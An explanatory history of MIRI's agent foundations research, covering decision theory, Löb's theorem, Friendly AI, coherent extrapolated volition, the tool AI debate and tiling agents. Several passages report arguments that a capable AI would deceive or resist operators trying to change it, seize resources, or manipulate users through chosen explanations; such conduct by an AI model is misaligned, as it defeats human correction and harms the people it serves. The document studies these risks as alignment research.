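# A history of the agent foundations research program

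## What agent foundations research is and who did it

Agent foundations is a mostly mathematical branch of AI safety research. Researchers in the field study what an agent is, and how one could reason, decide and pursue goals reliably enough to be safe. The work draws on decision theory, probability and mathematical logic, but a reader needs only a little of each to follow its history. The field developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, its first aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that the goals of such a system would be a serious problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that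 problem. Most agent foundations work now happens outside MIRI.

### Agents, utilities and decisions

An agent, in this literature, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the standard model as a loop in which the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number scoring how well things are going. Each action can depend on everything that came before it, so mathematically it is a function of all the earlier actions, observations and rewards. Someone playing a video game fits the model well, with button presses as the actions and the pixels on the screen as the observations.

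A reward signal is one way to give an agent a goal. A more general way is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent is rarely sure what its actions will lead to, it also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

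$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has something to carry, whatever the weather, and that outcome has a utility of 5. Without it, the walker either gets wet (utility 0) or stays dry with free hands (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The choice depends on the size of the utilities as well as their order. If they were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the walker would rank the three outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility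 of 4.4 and taking it would have 4.

In the loop, the weather forecast is an observation and taking the umbrella is an action. An agent that follows the rule calculates the expected utility of each available action and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Mathematicians write this choice as "arg max".

Many of the problems researchers later worked on come from this seemingly simple step. To apply the rule, an agent must know what would happen under each action, including those it will not take. The loop also places the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by a fixed channel in each direction. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. The best-known is AIXI, an idealised learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and that no computer could run. A real machine is part of the world it acts on and much smaller than that world, a situation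 called embedded agency.

### Why some researchers wanted the theory first

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. MIRI's first technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), makes the fullest early case for approaching it through a theory of agents. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they did not expect such a system to come about by default. They argued that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a very capable agent would have a reason to take resources that people are using, even if it did not want power for its own sake. It would also have a reason to deceive or resist operators who tried to change it.

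Soares and Fallenstein argue that building a system, testing it and fixing what goes wrong is not enough, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about behaviour in a richer setting. They cite an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that improves designs by mutation and selection, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the parts of the board that seemed relevant. Test results are even weaker evidence when the system can find plans that its testers cannot.

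So Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding in addition to tests. They meant a precise statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. They proposed to start with the statement of the problem, because nobody can write the explanation until the system exists.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a foundation for general intelligence, and their model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies and work back from the ends. The full tree is far too large to build, so practical programs use shortcuts. But Soares and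 Fallenstein say that without the idea of the tree, it would be very hard to justify confidence in any shortcut.

The chess story shows that an idealised theory can be useful even when nobody can run it, but not that the theory has to come first. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields application came before theory. They argue for starting with theory here because a mistake with a superintelligent system might be impossible to undo. They add that ordinary AI research might never supply the missing theory, since poorly understood methods could be good enough to produce a powerful system but not good enough to align one. They also don't think people could leave the question to a clever AI, because a system with reasons to deceive its programmers could not be trusted to tell them how to prevent deception.

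In *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, an early reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machine intelligence existed. The reader thought safety and capability would have to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely helpful in thinking about safety. Companies have since built very powerful systems without the kind of theory the agenda called for, as Soares and Fallenstein feared. It remains an open question whether aligning such systems requires the theory. MIRI now believes the field is not on track to solve alignment before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI.

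### Löb's theorem

One result from mathematical logic turns up again and again in this research. It concerns formal systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules of inference, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A system like this is rich enough to express claims about its own proofs, among them "P is provable". One would hope that it could also prove, for every statement P, that if P is provable then P is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it can do so only in the trivial cases. If a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it already proves P. With □X standing for "X is provable", the theorem takes one line:

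$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives in full, uses a self-referential sentence B that is equivalent to "if B is provable, then P". It assumes that the system proves "if P is provable, then P". The next steps take place inside the system. If B is provable, then so is "if B is provable, then P". The fact that B is provable is itself provable, so P is provable too and, by the assumption, true. The system has now proved "if B is provable, then P", which is equivalent to B, so it has proved B. It can therefore also prove that B is provable, and P follows.

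Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" means that 0 = 1 is not provable, and so that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about itself also proves 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

A machine that acts only on what it can prove would naturally infer that a successor that reasons the same way is sound, because the machine itself is sound. Löb's theorem obstructs this inference, a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call the Löbian obstacle. They acknowledge that a practical machine would mostly reason with probabilities, which could mean that the difficulty is an artefact of formal logic, but they reply that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

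### Two senses of the name

MIRI published the agenda on 23 December 2014 without "agent foundations" in its title. According to a later note to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI added the phrase in 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a second one on machine learning. MIRI planned to spend about half of its researchers' time on each, according to its *New paper* (2016). Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later gave another reason for the name, which was that some people thought it better indicated the kind of alignment research MIRI was doing.

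The name then spread to work that had little to do with the agenda, and people began to misunderstand each other. The person who started the LessWrong thread *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations* believed that MIRI had given up on its main approach to understanding agency. Bensinger replied that MIRI had scaled back a different set of projects in its 2020 strategy update, and that work on agent foundations was continuing. The original poster then distinguished two meanings of the term.

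In the narrow sense, agent foundations is work on the problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda. Bensinger used the term similarly. He included work toward the agenda, which had a large focus on highly reliable agent design, the study of how an agent could reason and decide dependably whatever its goal. He also included work on embedded agency, which he regarded as mostly the same problems plus the problem of keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. In the broad sense, agent foundations is any research toward a basic understanding of how agency works, though the thread's opening post excludes alignment methods that treat the abilities of a machine learning system as a black box.

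Bensinger also thought "agency foundations" might have been a better name. The researchers wanted to understand the components of agency, such as planning, self-modelling and optimisation. They did not propose to build an open-ended agent, and Bensinger said the first AGI systems (AI able to do most intellectual work that people can) should almost certainly not be agents in every sense of the word.

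### The people

Yudkowsky set the institute's direction from the beginning. In 2006 he began writing blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI, which led to the creation of LessWrong. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2014 agenda and is now MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky in 2025. Benja Fallenstein, the agenda's other author, worked on how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself, and wrote a technical report on this with Soares that came out with MIRI's *New report* (2015).

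Scott Garrabrant was on MIRI's Agent Foundations team until the team left the institute at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky by then doubted that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough. Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant and had worked on probabilities for logical statements since at least 2012, lost his job when the team left. MIRI described the change as a parting of ways, but Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

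Paul Christiano wrote a technical report for MIRI on reasoners who do not know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Vanessa Kosoy wrote the "learning-theoretic agenda", an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power. *Agent Foundations*, a page from MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, lists her as a MIRI research associate. She now pursues the agenda at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a small group she describes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, and as a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel.

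### Phases of the program

The dates below mostly follow MIRI's own history, and some phases overlap. MIRI (2024) said it turned to policy because it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had relatively more hope that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development.

| Years | Phase | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Founding | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses start the Singularity Institute to hasten smarter-than-human AI. |
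| 2000–2003 | Turn to Friendly AI | Yudkowsky comes to see the goals of such an AI as a problem, and the institute changes course. |
| 2006–2012 | Building a community | Yudkowsky's blog posts lead to LessWrong; the institute co-founds and runs the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. |
| 2013–2016 | Mathematical research | The institute becomes MIRI, runs research workshops and publishes the 2014 agenda. |
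| 2016 | Machine learning agenda | MIRI plans to split its research time between two agendas. |
| 2017–2020 | New and private research | MIRI adds engineering-heavy projects and, from 2018, keeps results internal by default. |
| 2018–2019 | Embedded agency | Demski and Garrabrant recast the open problems as those of an agent inside its world. |
| 2020–2022 | Loss of confidence | MIRI's leaders become pessimistic about its research; it publishes essays and dialogues on AI risk. |
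| 2023–2024 | Communication and policy | MIRI shifts its priorities to the public and governments; the Agent Foundations team leaves. |
| 2024–2026 | Work outside MIRI | Independent researchers and small groups such as CORAL carry on; MIRI calls for a halt to AI development. |

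## Friendly AI research before the mathematical turn, 2000 to 2012

The Singularity Institute's founders wanted to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. On that assumption, it made sense to build such an AI before anyone developed something like nanotechnological weapons. Yudkowsky had held this view since the 1990s, and his reasons for giving it up shaped most of what the institute did next.

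### The premise Yudkowsky gave up

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument he had made in 1997. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility doesn't affect which action has the highest expected utility. One can therefore act as if life has a meaning. People have failed for thousands of years to agree on what that meaning is, so they should build a superintelligence to find out. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity must believe either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right, and in the second case the objection has no force.

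Yudkowsky later found many flaws in this argument. It treats utility as a quantity that outcomes contain, but utility only expresses preferences between outcomes. A world where everything is worth 100 would drop out of the calculation just as well as one where everything is worth 0. He had also assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what is right would feel bound to do it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, from the same series, he traced the error to equating "right" with whatever argument would compel every possible mind.

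Yudkowsky finally abandoned the premise when he arrived at the general idea of an optimisation process, meaning any process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. By his account in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection. Then, for a science fiction story, he made up a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought or evolution. These three very different examples let him see steering as mechanical. A machine needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function over the outcomes, and it will steer just as well whatever the utility function is. He concluded that his own 1997 design would have killed everyone and turned the reachable universe into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

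Accounts differ on when the change happened. MIRI puts it sometime between 2000 and 2003. But according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated mission in July 2000 was already to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he had acknowledged the problem at the age of twenty, between September 1999 and September 2000. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he places the final break after a paper he drafted in 2002, but warns that he is unsure of the order of events and the year. The accounts fit together if he changed his mind in stages. In 2001 he recommended designing for friendliness as a precaution, though he wasn't sure that a superintelligence could have a pointless goal. A year or more later he thought his earlier design would have produced a pointless goal.

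### Creating Friendly AI

During the precautionary stage, Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design document nearly as long as a book. He used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He expected such systems to improve far beyond the human level, perhaps quickly. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and he assumed that nobody could restrain it by force.

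No programmer can list the right action for every situation, so the AI has to work out the right action from more basic goals. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side has fewer accidents and send the cars there.

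Yudkowsky's design applies the same approach to the AI's basic goals. The AI treats its current goals as its best estimate of what Friendliness is, not as final, and it treats whatever its programmers tell it as evidence. If they say that an action is harmful, the AI becomes more confident that it is harmful, and it can revise that opinion when they correct themselves. It is also supposed to consider how it came to have its goals, so that it can recognise a typing mistake in its own code as a mistake. Such an AI would have a reason to welcome correction, unlike an ordinary expected utility maximiser, because a future self with different goals would do worse by the maximiser's present goals.

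The design assumes that the AI can already understand what its programmers mean. Yudkowsky also left the target vague. He summarized Friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but said this summary was meant for human readers and was inadequate for an AI. Three years later he judged that he had not come close to getting the theory right, although he could see the beginnings of his next proposal in that early theory.

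### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

That proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), was an attempt to say what a Friendly AI should want. Yudkowsky was more worried about a harder part of the problem, which was how to specify any goal at all without disaster. His example was an AI that is trained to make people smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thought keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself was "relatively straightforward" in theory, but the Löbian obstacle later made that judgement look optimistic.

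Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but Yudkowsky would say his "volition" is for B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky extended the idea beyond missing facts. The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". If Fred decided to kill Steve, he might believe he was protecting others when his real motive was hatred. If he also believed that hatred never justifies killing, and hoped to outgrow his hatred, his volition would not include killing Steve.

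For humanity as a whole, the AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky described three things that should make it more cautious:

- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when nobody can tell whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

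The AI would weigh wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people held them, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if people's distant future selves valued cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

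Why not simply give the AI a list of good moral principles? Yudkowsky's answer was that people care about far more than any list contains. He pictured human values as a sum of hundreds of components:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

An AI given perfect copies of the first ten items on the list would disregard the other 235, and might, for instance, keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. A list also offers no remedy if its authors chose badly. Coherent extrapolated volition was supposed to be only an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure humanity would prefer. If people's extrapolated wishes opposed having such an AI, it would replace itself or shut down.

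Yudkowsky never specified the procedure. He wrote that the AI would take its knowledge of Fred's brain, do "something complicated" and produce Fred's volition. He called his three measures ad hoc, and within two days of writing the essay he had changed his mind about the rules for combining wishes, because a demand for broad agreement could make the programmers' first version too hard to replace. He was also still working on a circularity, since the AI has to predict a future that its own decisions will do much to shape. And he did not know whether different starting procedures would lead to the same result. If not, the programmers' choice of starting procedure would strongly affect the result, which he had hoped to avoid. He has since narrowed the proposal. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a LessWrong reference page he co-edited, recommends it only to people who are extremely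 confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target.

### Blogging, conferences and little formal research

From about 2006 the institute put most of its effort into finding people who might care about the problem. Yudkowsky wrote his long series of blog posts, and in late 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about how abruptly AI would overtake humans. Yudkowsky expected that one system might improve itself very fast, while Hanson expected progress to be spread across many projects. The annual Singularity Summit brought in a wider public. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, valued it as a place to spread these ideas, as he explained in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. He wanted its research to produce tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly.

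The institute produced few technical papers in these years. Its main theoretical advance, in decision theory, came largely through discussion on LessWrong.

### Newcomb's problem and two new decision theories

A self-improving AI can rewrite the rule by which it makes decisions. If the rule gives results that the AI would regret, the AI has a reason to change it, and its designers can no longer predict its behaviour from the original rule. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a theory that could describe agents that rewrite their own code and keep stable preferences, which Edge's author profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* calls a "reflective decision theory". His test case was a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

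In Newcomb's problem, a very good predictor sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left. Suppose it is right 99% of the time, whatever the player does, and that utility is simply money. Taking the choice as evidence about the prediction gives these expected values:

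$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

This method, called evidential decision theory, favours taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can bring about, and the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. If the probability that this box is full is $p$, taking it alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$, so taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of $p$. Defenders of causal decision theory accept that one-boxers leave richer, but say this is because the predictor rewards irrational people.

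This defence has an awkward consequence for an AI that can edit itself. If a causal agent learns about the game before the predictor examines the agent, it can still influence the prediction. Following its own theory, it will therefore rewrite itself to take one box and stop following that theory. Good predictors are also more plausible for machines than for people, because one program can read or copy another.

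Evidential decision theory also has a problem. Suppose a gene causes both a throat disease and a liking for chewing gum, and gum slightly relieves the disease. An evidential agent may refuse the gum because chewing it would be evidence that the agent has the gene, even though refusing cannot change its genes.

Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory to handle both Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum problem. He outlined it on LessWrong in 2009 and set it out in a long paper in 2010. The agent decides as if it were choosing the output of the computation it is running. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect run the same computation, so the output determines both the prediction and the act, and the agent takes one box. In the chewing gum problem, the gene does not depend on the computation's output, so the agent chews the gum. The theory requires an account of what would follow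 if a computation gave a different output from the one it actually gives, and Yudkowsky had no general mathematics for that.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in August 2009. A puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had posted there that March shows how it differs. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the player for $100. On heads it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. An agent that updates on this fact sees only a loss of $100 and refuses, as timeless decision theory does. Before the toss, however, being someone who pays is worth

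$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

Dai's agent pays because it chooses the response to an observation that would be best across all the worlds it considered possible at the start, each weighted by its original probability. It does not narrow down those worlds when it observes something. Such an agent has no reason to wish it had committed itself beforehand. Critics find it strange to pay for the benefit of a world that the agent knows is not the real one. Yudkowsky and Soares later developed both theories into functional decision theory.

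### Karnofsky's critique and the argument over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in a June 2010 comment on GiveWell's blog (2010) that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend it. He thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had any, it would make human extinction more likely.

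Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked it. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if someone then switched the AI on. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where security proofs still turn out to be wrong, or to use the wrong definition of security, after decades of practice. The AI's model of the world could also have flaws that appear only after it has begun to change things. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one allowed for no experiments.

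Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI". He described an agent as software that calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no goal that misleading the user would serve. Karnofsky thought nearly all software allowed this separation and AGI probably would too. He argued that a tool could then help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make theories of Friendliness developed beforehand unnecessary.

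Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the problems begin with displaying the tool's results. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions. Users would likewise be unable to check a tool's proposed cure for cancer. The designers would therefore ask for explanations that people can understand, and the program would have to model its users and choose among explanations by their effect on them. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports, with 99.999% reliability, that the patient will soon die of it. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the report has met its targets by getting rid of the disease at no cost.

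This does not quite refute Karnofsky, because his tool's second step was only supposed to print a summary, not maximise anything. They disagreed about whether a plain summary of a superhuman plan would be useful to people, and Yudkowsky gave good reasons to doubt it. He was less convincing about the value of human approval. He said he had thought a good deal about what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion, but had not got far in stating it precisely. His other main point was that a safe tool would need the same specialists as a safe agent, people who can tell from a mathematical design what it would do in the world.

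Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, also argued that because agents are more useful than tools, a seventh team might build an agent even if the first six built only tools. Karnofsky had anticipated a similar argument. He thought that people reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. The development of large language models has since supported part of each position. Their developers did not write a utility function for them, and most people first encountered them as programs that answer questions, but companies then turned them into agents.

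Karnofsky also thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would eventually seem meaningless or beside the point. He thought specialised software might change the world first, or developers might build good behaviour into AI as an ordinary part of making it useful. Muehlhauser replied that the institute was not committed to one design, and that its researchers would judge which approaches were still relevant. Karnofsky answered that donors should expect more of an organisation with such a broad mission, because they have fewer definite results to judge it by.

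Karnofsky thought the institute itself had few impressive endorsements, showed little willingness to test its ideas against outside standards, and believed it was superior in rationality when its achievements did not support this. A theft in 2009 had cost it $118,803, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget that year. He also pointed out that the staff spent most of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of on AI or the theory of Friendliness. Muehlhauser had read a draft and conceded much of this, including that the leadership had often been irrational about running the organisation. He defended the outreach by arguing that a research team would need a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had been unable to find either until very recently. In 2013 the institute gave up most of its outreach to concentrate on mathematical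 research.

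## Highly reliable agent design and the first technical agenda, 2013 to 2014

In 2012 the institute still ran a conference and taught rationality as well as doing research. By April 2013 it was concentrating on research alone, and *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) explains why. The rationality training had become a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University, a teaching organisation in California, had bought the conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute took its present name so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University. It also cut back its publicity work because it was unsure how much good more publicity would do, and because research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige than MIRI, were taking up the subject.

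### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) counted more peer-reviewed publications for 2012 than for all earlier years together, although some would not appear until 2013. MIRI now thought it had written enough introductions to its ideas, especially with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the way. It still wanted research on strategy, such as how AI might develop and what people could usefully do about it, but few people knew the subject well enough to do it.

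MIRI divided research on how to build a Friendly AI into philosophy problems and math problems. Nobody could yet precisely state the philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values. Math problems, such as the Löbian obstacle, were precise enough that a mathematician could work on them without sharing any of MIRI's opinions about AI. When MIRI posted a draft of one result on its blog, Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

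Muehlhauser hoped that philosophy problems would become math problems. In MIRI's November 2013 essay *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, he used the study of causation as his example. Philosophers had argued for centuries about whether people could learn what causes what without experiments. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observational data are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that finds causes in seconds. Muehlhauser warned that people often leave something out when they turn philosophy into mathematics. Some sophisticated thinkers had taken Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that favours simple hypotheses, for a perfect theory of learning from experience. It turned out to have subtle gaps, and Muehlhauser thought a similar mistake in a self-improving AI could be fatal.

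Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had somewhat different reasons for the change, which they explained in October 2013 to the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, Karnofsky, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a transcript. Yudkowsky thought nobody else was dealing with the problem, so he wanted to gather people who could solve its theoretical parts. Muehlhauser agreed, but he also expected technical work to attract very able people, who could then think about strategy too. And he thought researchers could answer some strategic questions, such as how much harder a Friendly AI is to build than an unfriendly one, only by trying to design a Friendly AI.

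### The research workshops

MIRI did much of its early mathematics at small workshops. The four participants in the first, in November 2012, were Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano. They worked on how a system could reason about its own beliefs. In 1936 Alfred Tarski had published a proof that a consistent formal language of the usual kind cannot define truth for its own sentences. The group found a partial way around this by using probabilities, which let a system describe its own degrees of belief almost exactly. They also began work on a probabilistic version of set theory.

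Twelve people came to the second workshop, in April 2013. For later workshops, MIRI planned to invite four to eight people and spend about $5,000 each time. It was short of money for hiring and wanted to find out cheaply which people and formats produced results before it took on staff. Meanwhile Yudkowsky was to write up open problems so that outside mathematicians could work on them. More workshops followed in December 2013 and 2014. Besides the work on probability, they contributed to a paper on programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code.

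These papers changed some people's opinion of the institute. One LessWrong reader wrote in 2013 that a year earlier the institute had seemed to be stalling and spending its money on Harry Potter fan fiction, which Yudkowsky was writing at the time.

### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) is about an AI that builds a slightly better AI, which builds a better one in turn. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called such systems "tiling" agents because the same design repeats like a pattern of tiles. They wanted to know how each agent could be justified in approving the next.

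Yudkowsky thought self-modifying agents might need something like mathematical proof, because small risks add up. If each modification has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that at least one of 1,000 modifications does so is about 63%. Proofs don't accumulate risk this way, because if the axioms are true, the thousandth theorem is as safe as the first. Yudkowsky also expected early self-modification to take place inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for proofs to be practical.

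In the simplest model, a parent agent has a goal G and reasons in a formal system T, which is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. It takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves G. It is considering whether to build a child that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The difficulty arises as follows:

1. The parent reads the child's code and proves that the child will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* achieves G.
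2. Before it can build the child, the parent must prove that whatever the child does will really achieve G.
3. It therefore needs to get from "T proves that *b* achieves G" to "*b* achieves G".
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that this inference is valid only if T already proves that *b* achieves G.
5. So the parent would have to prove in advance that every action the child might take achieves G. It can't do this, because some of the possible actions would not achieve G, and the child has not yet chosen among them.

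In symbols, with □ for "T proves", the parent has the first of these statements and needs the second:

$$\text{child does } b \to \Box(b \to G)$$

$$\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$$

The parent cannot avoid the problem by predicting exactly what the child will do, because a child it could predict would not be any smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The parent also cannot adopt the second statement as an axiom for its own system. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system would prove every statement, including that every action achieves G, so the parent would approve any action.

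A parent can approve a child that uses a weaker system. One can strengthen a system T by adding axioms which state that T's proofs are reliable, and repeat this step to reach higher levels. A parent ten levels above T can approve a child nine levels above it, but the tenth generation is back at T and cannot approve a child of its own. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, although the purpose was to build better agents. Starting at an infinitely high level doesn't help, because any descent through the levels ends after finitely many steps.

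Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two partial solutions. One uses an infinite series of systems, in which system number *n* accepts the proofs of the next system unless *n* encodes a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, no number encodes a contradiction, so every system accepts the proofs of the next. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the systems cannot prove that every system does so. But the first system in the series proves that set theory is inconsistent, which is a bad thing for an agent to believe.

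The other solution uses an unknown number *k*. If *k* is above zero, the child's proof that an action is safe for *k* steps lets the parent conclude that it is safe for *k* − 1 steps. Someone outside the system can see that *k* can be arbitrarily large, so the agents are safe for any number of steps. It is unclear what *k* would mean to the agents themselves.

A much easier solution is to have one rule for changes an agent makes to itself and another for what it does in the world, but an agent forbidden to change part of its own code could build a machine to change it. Nik Weaver, a mathematician outside MIRI, proposed a different solution in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He suggested that agents should act on what is "assertible", a notion he added to arithmetic, and showed that systems with this notion can in effect confirm their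 own soundness. He also pointed out that the problem is easier if the second agent is only allowed to help prove theorems, or if a machine is only allowed to rewrite certain parts of its code.

Realistic agents also have to deal with probabilities, which cause a further problem. In logic, new information never invalidates a proof, so an agent can safely let an unreliable program suggest proofs if a reliable program checks them. At worst, the unreliable program withholds a good proof. But new information can change the expected value of a bet. Suppose an agent accepts any bet with an expected value of at least $20. It will accept a bet that pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, because the expected value is $30. If the coin has already landed tails, the bet is worth only $10, and a program that withholds this fact can make the agent accept it anyway. Yudkowsky and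 Herreshoff could handle such cases only crudely, by making the agent observe every uncertain quantity before it acts.

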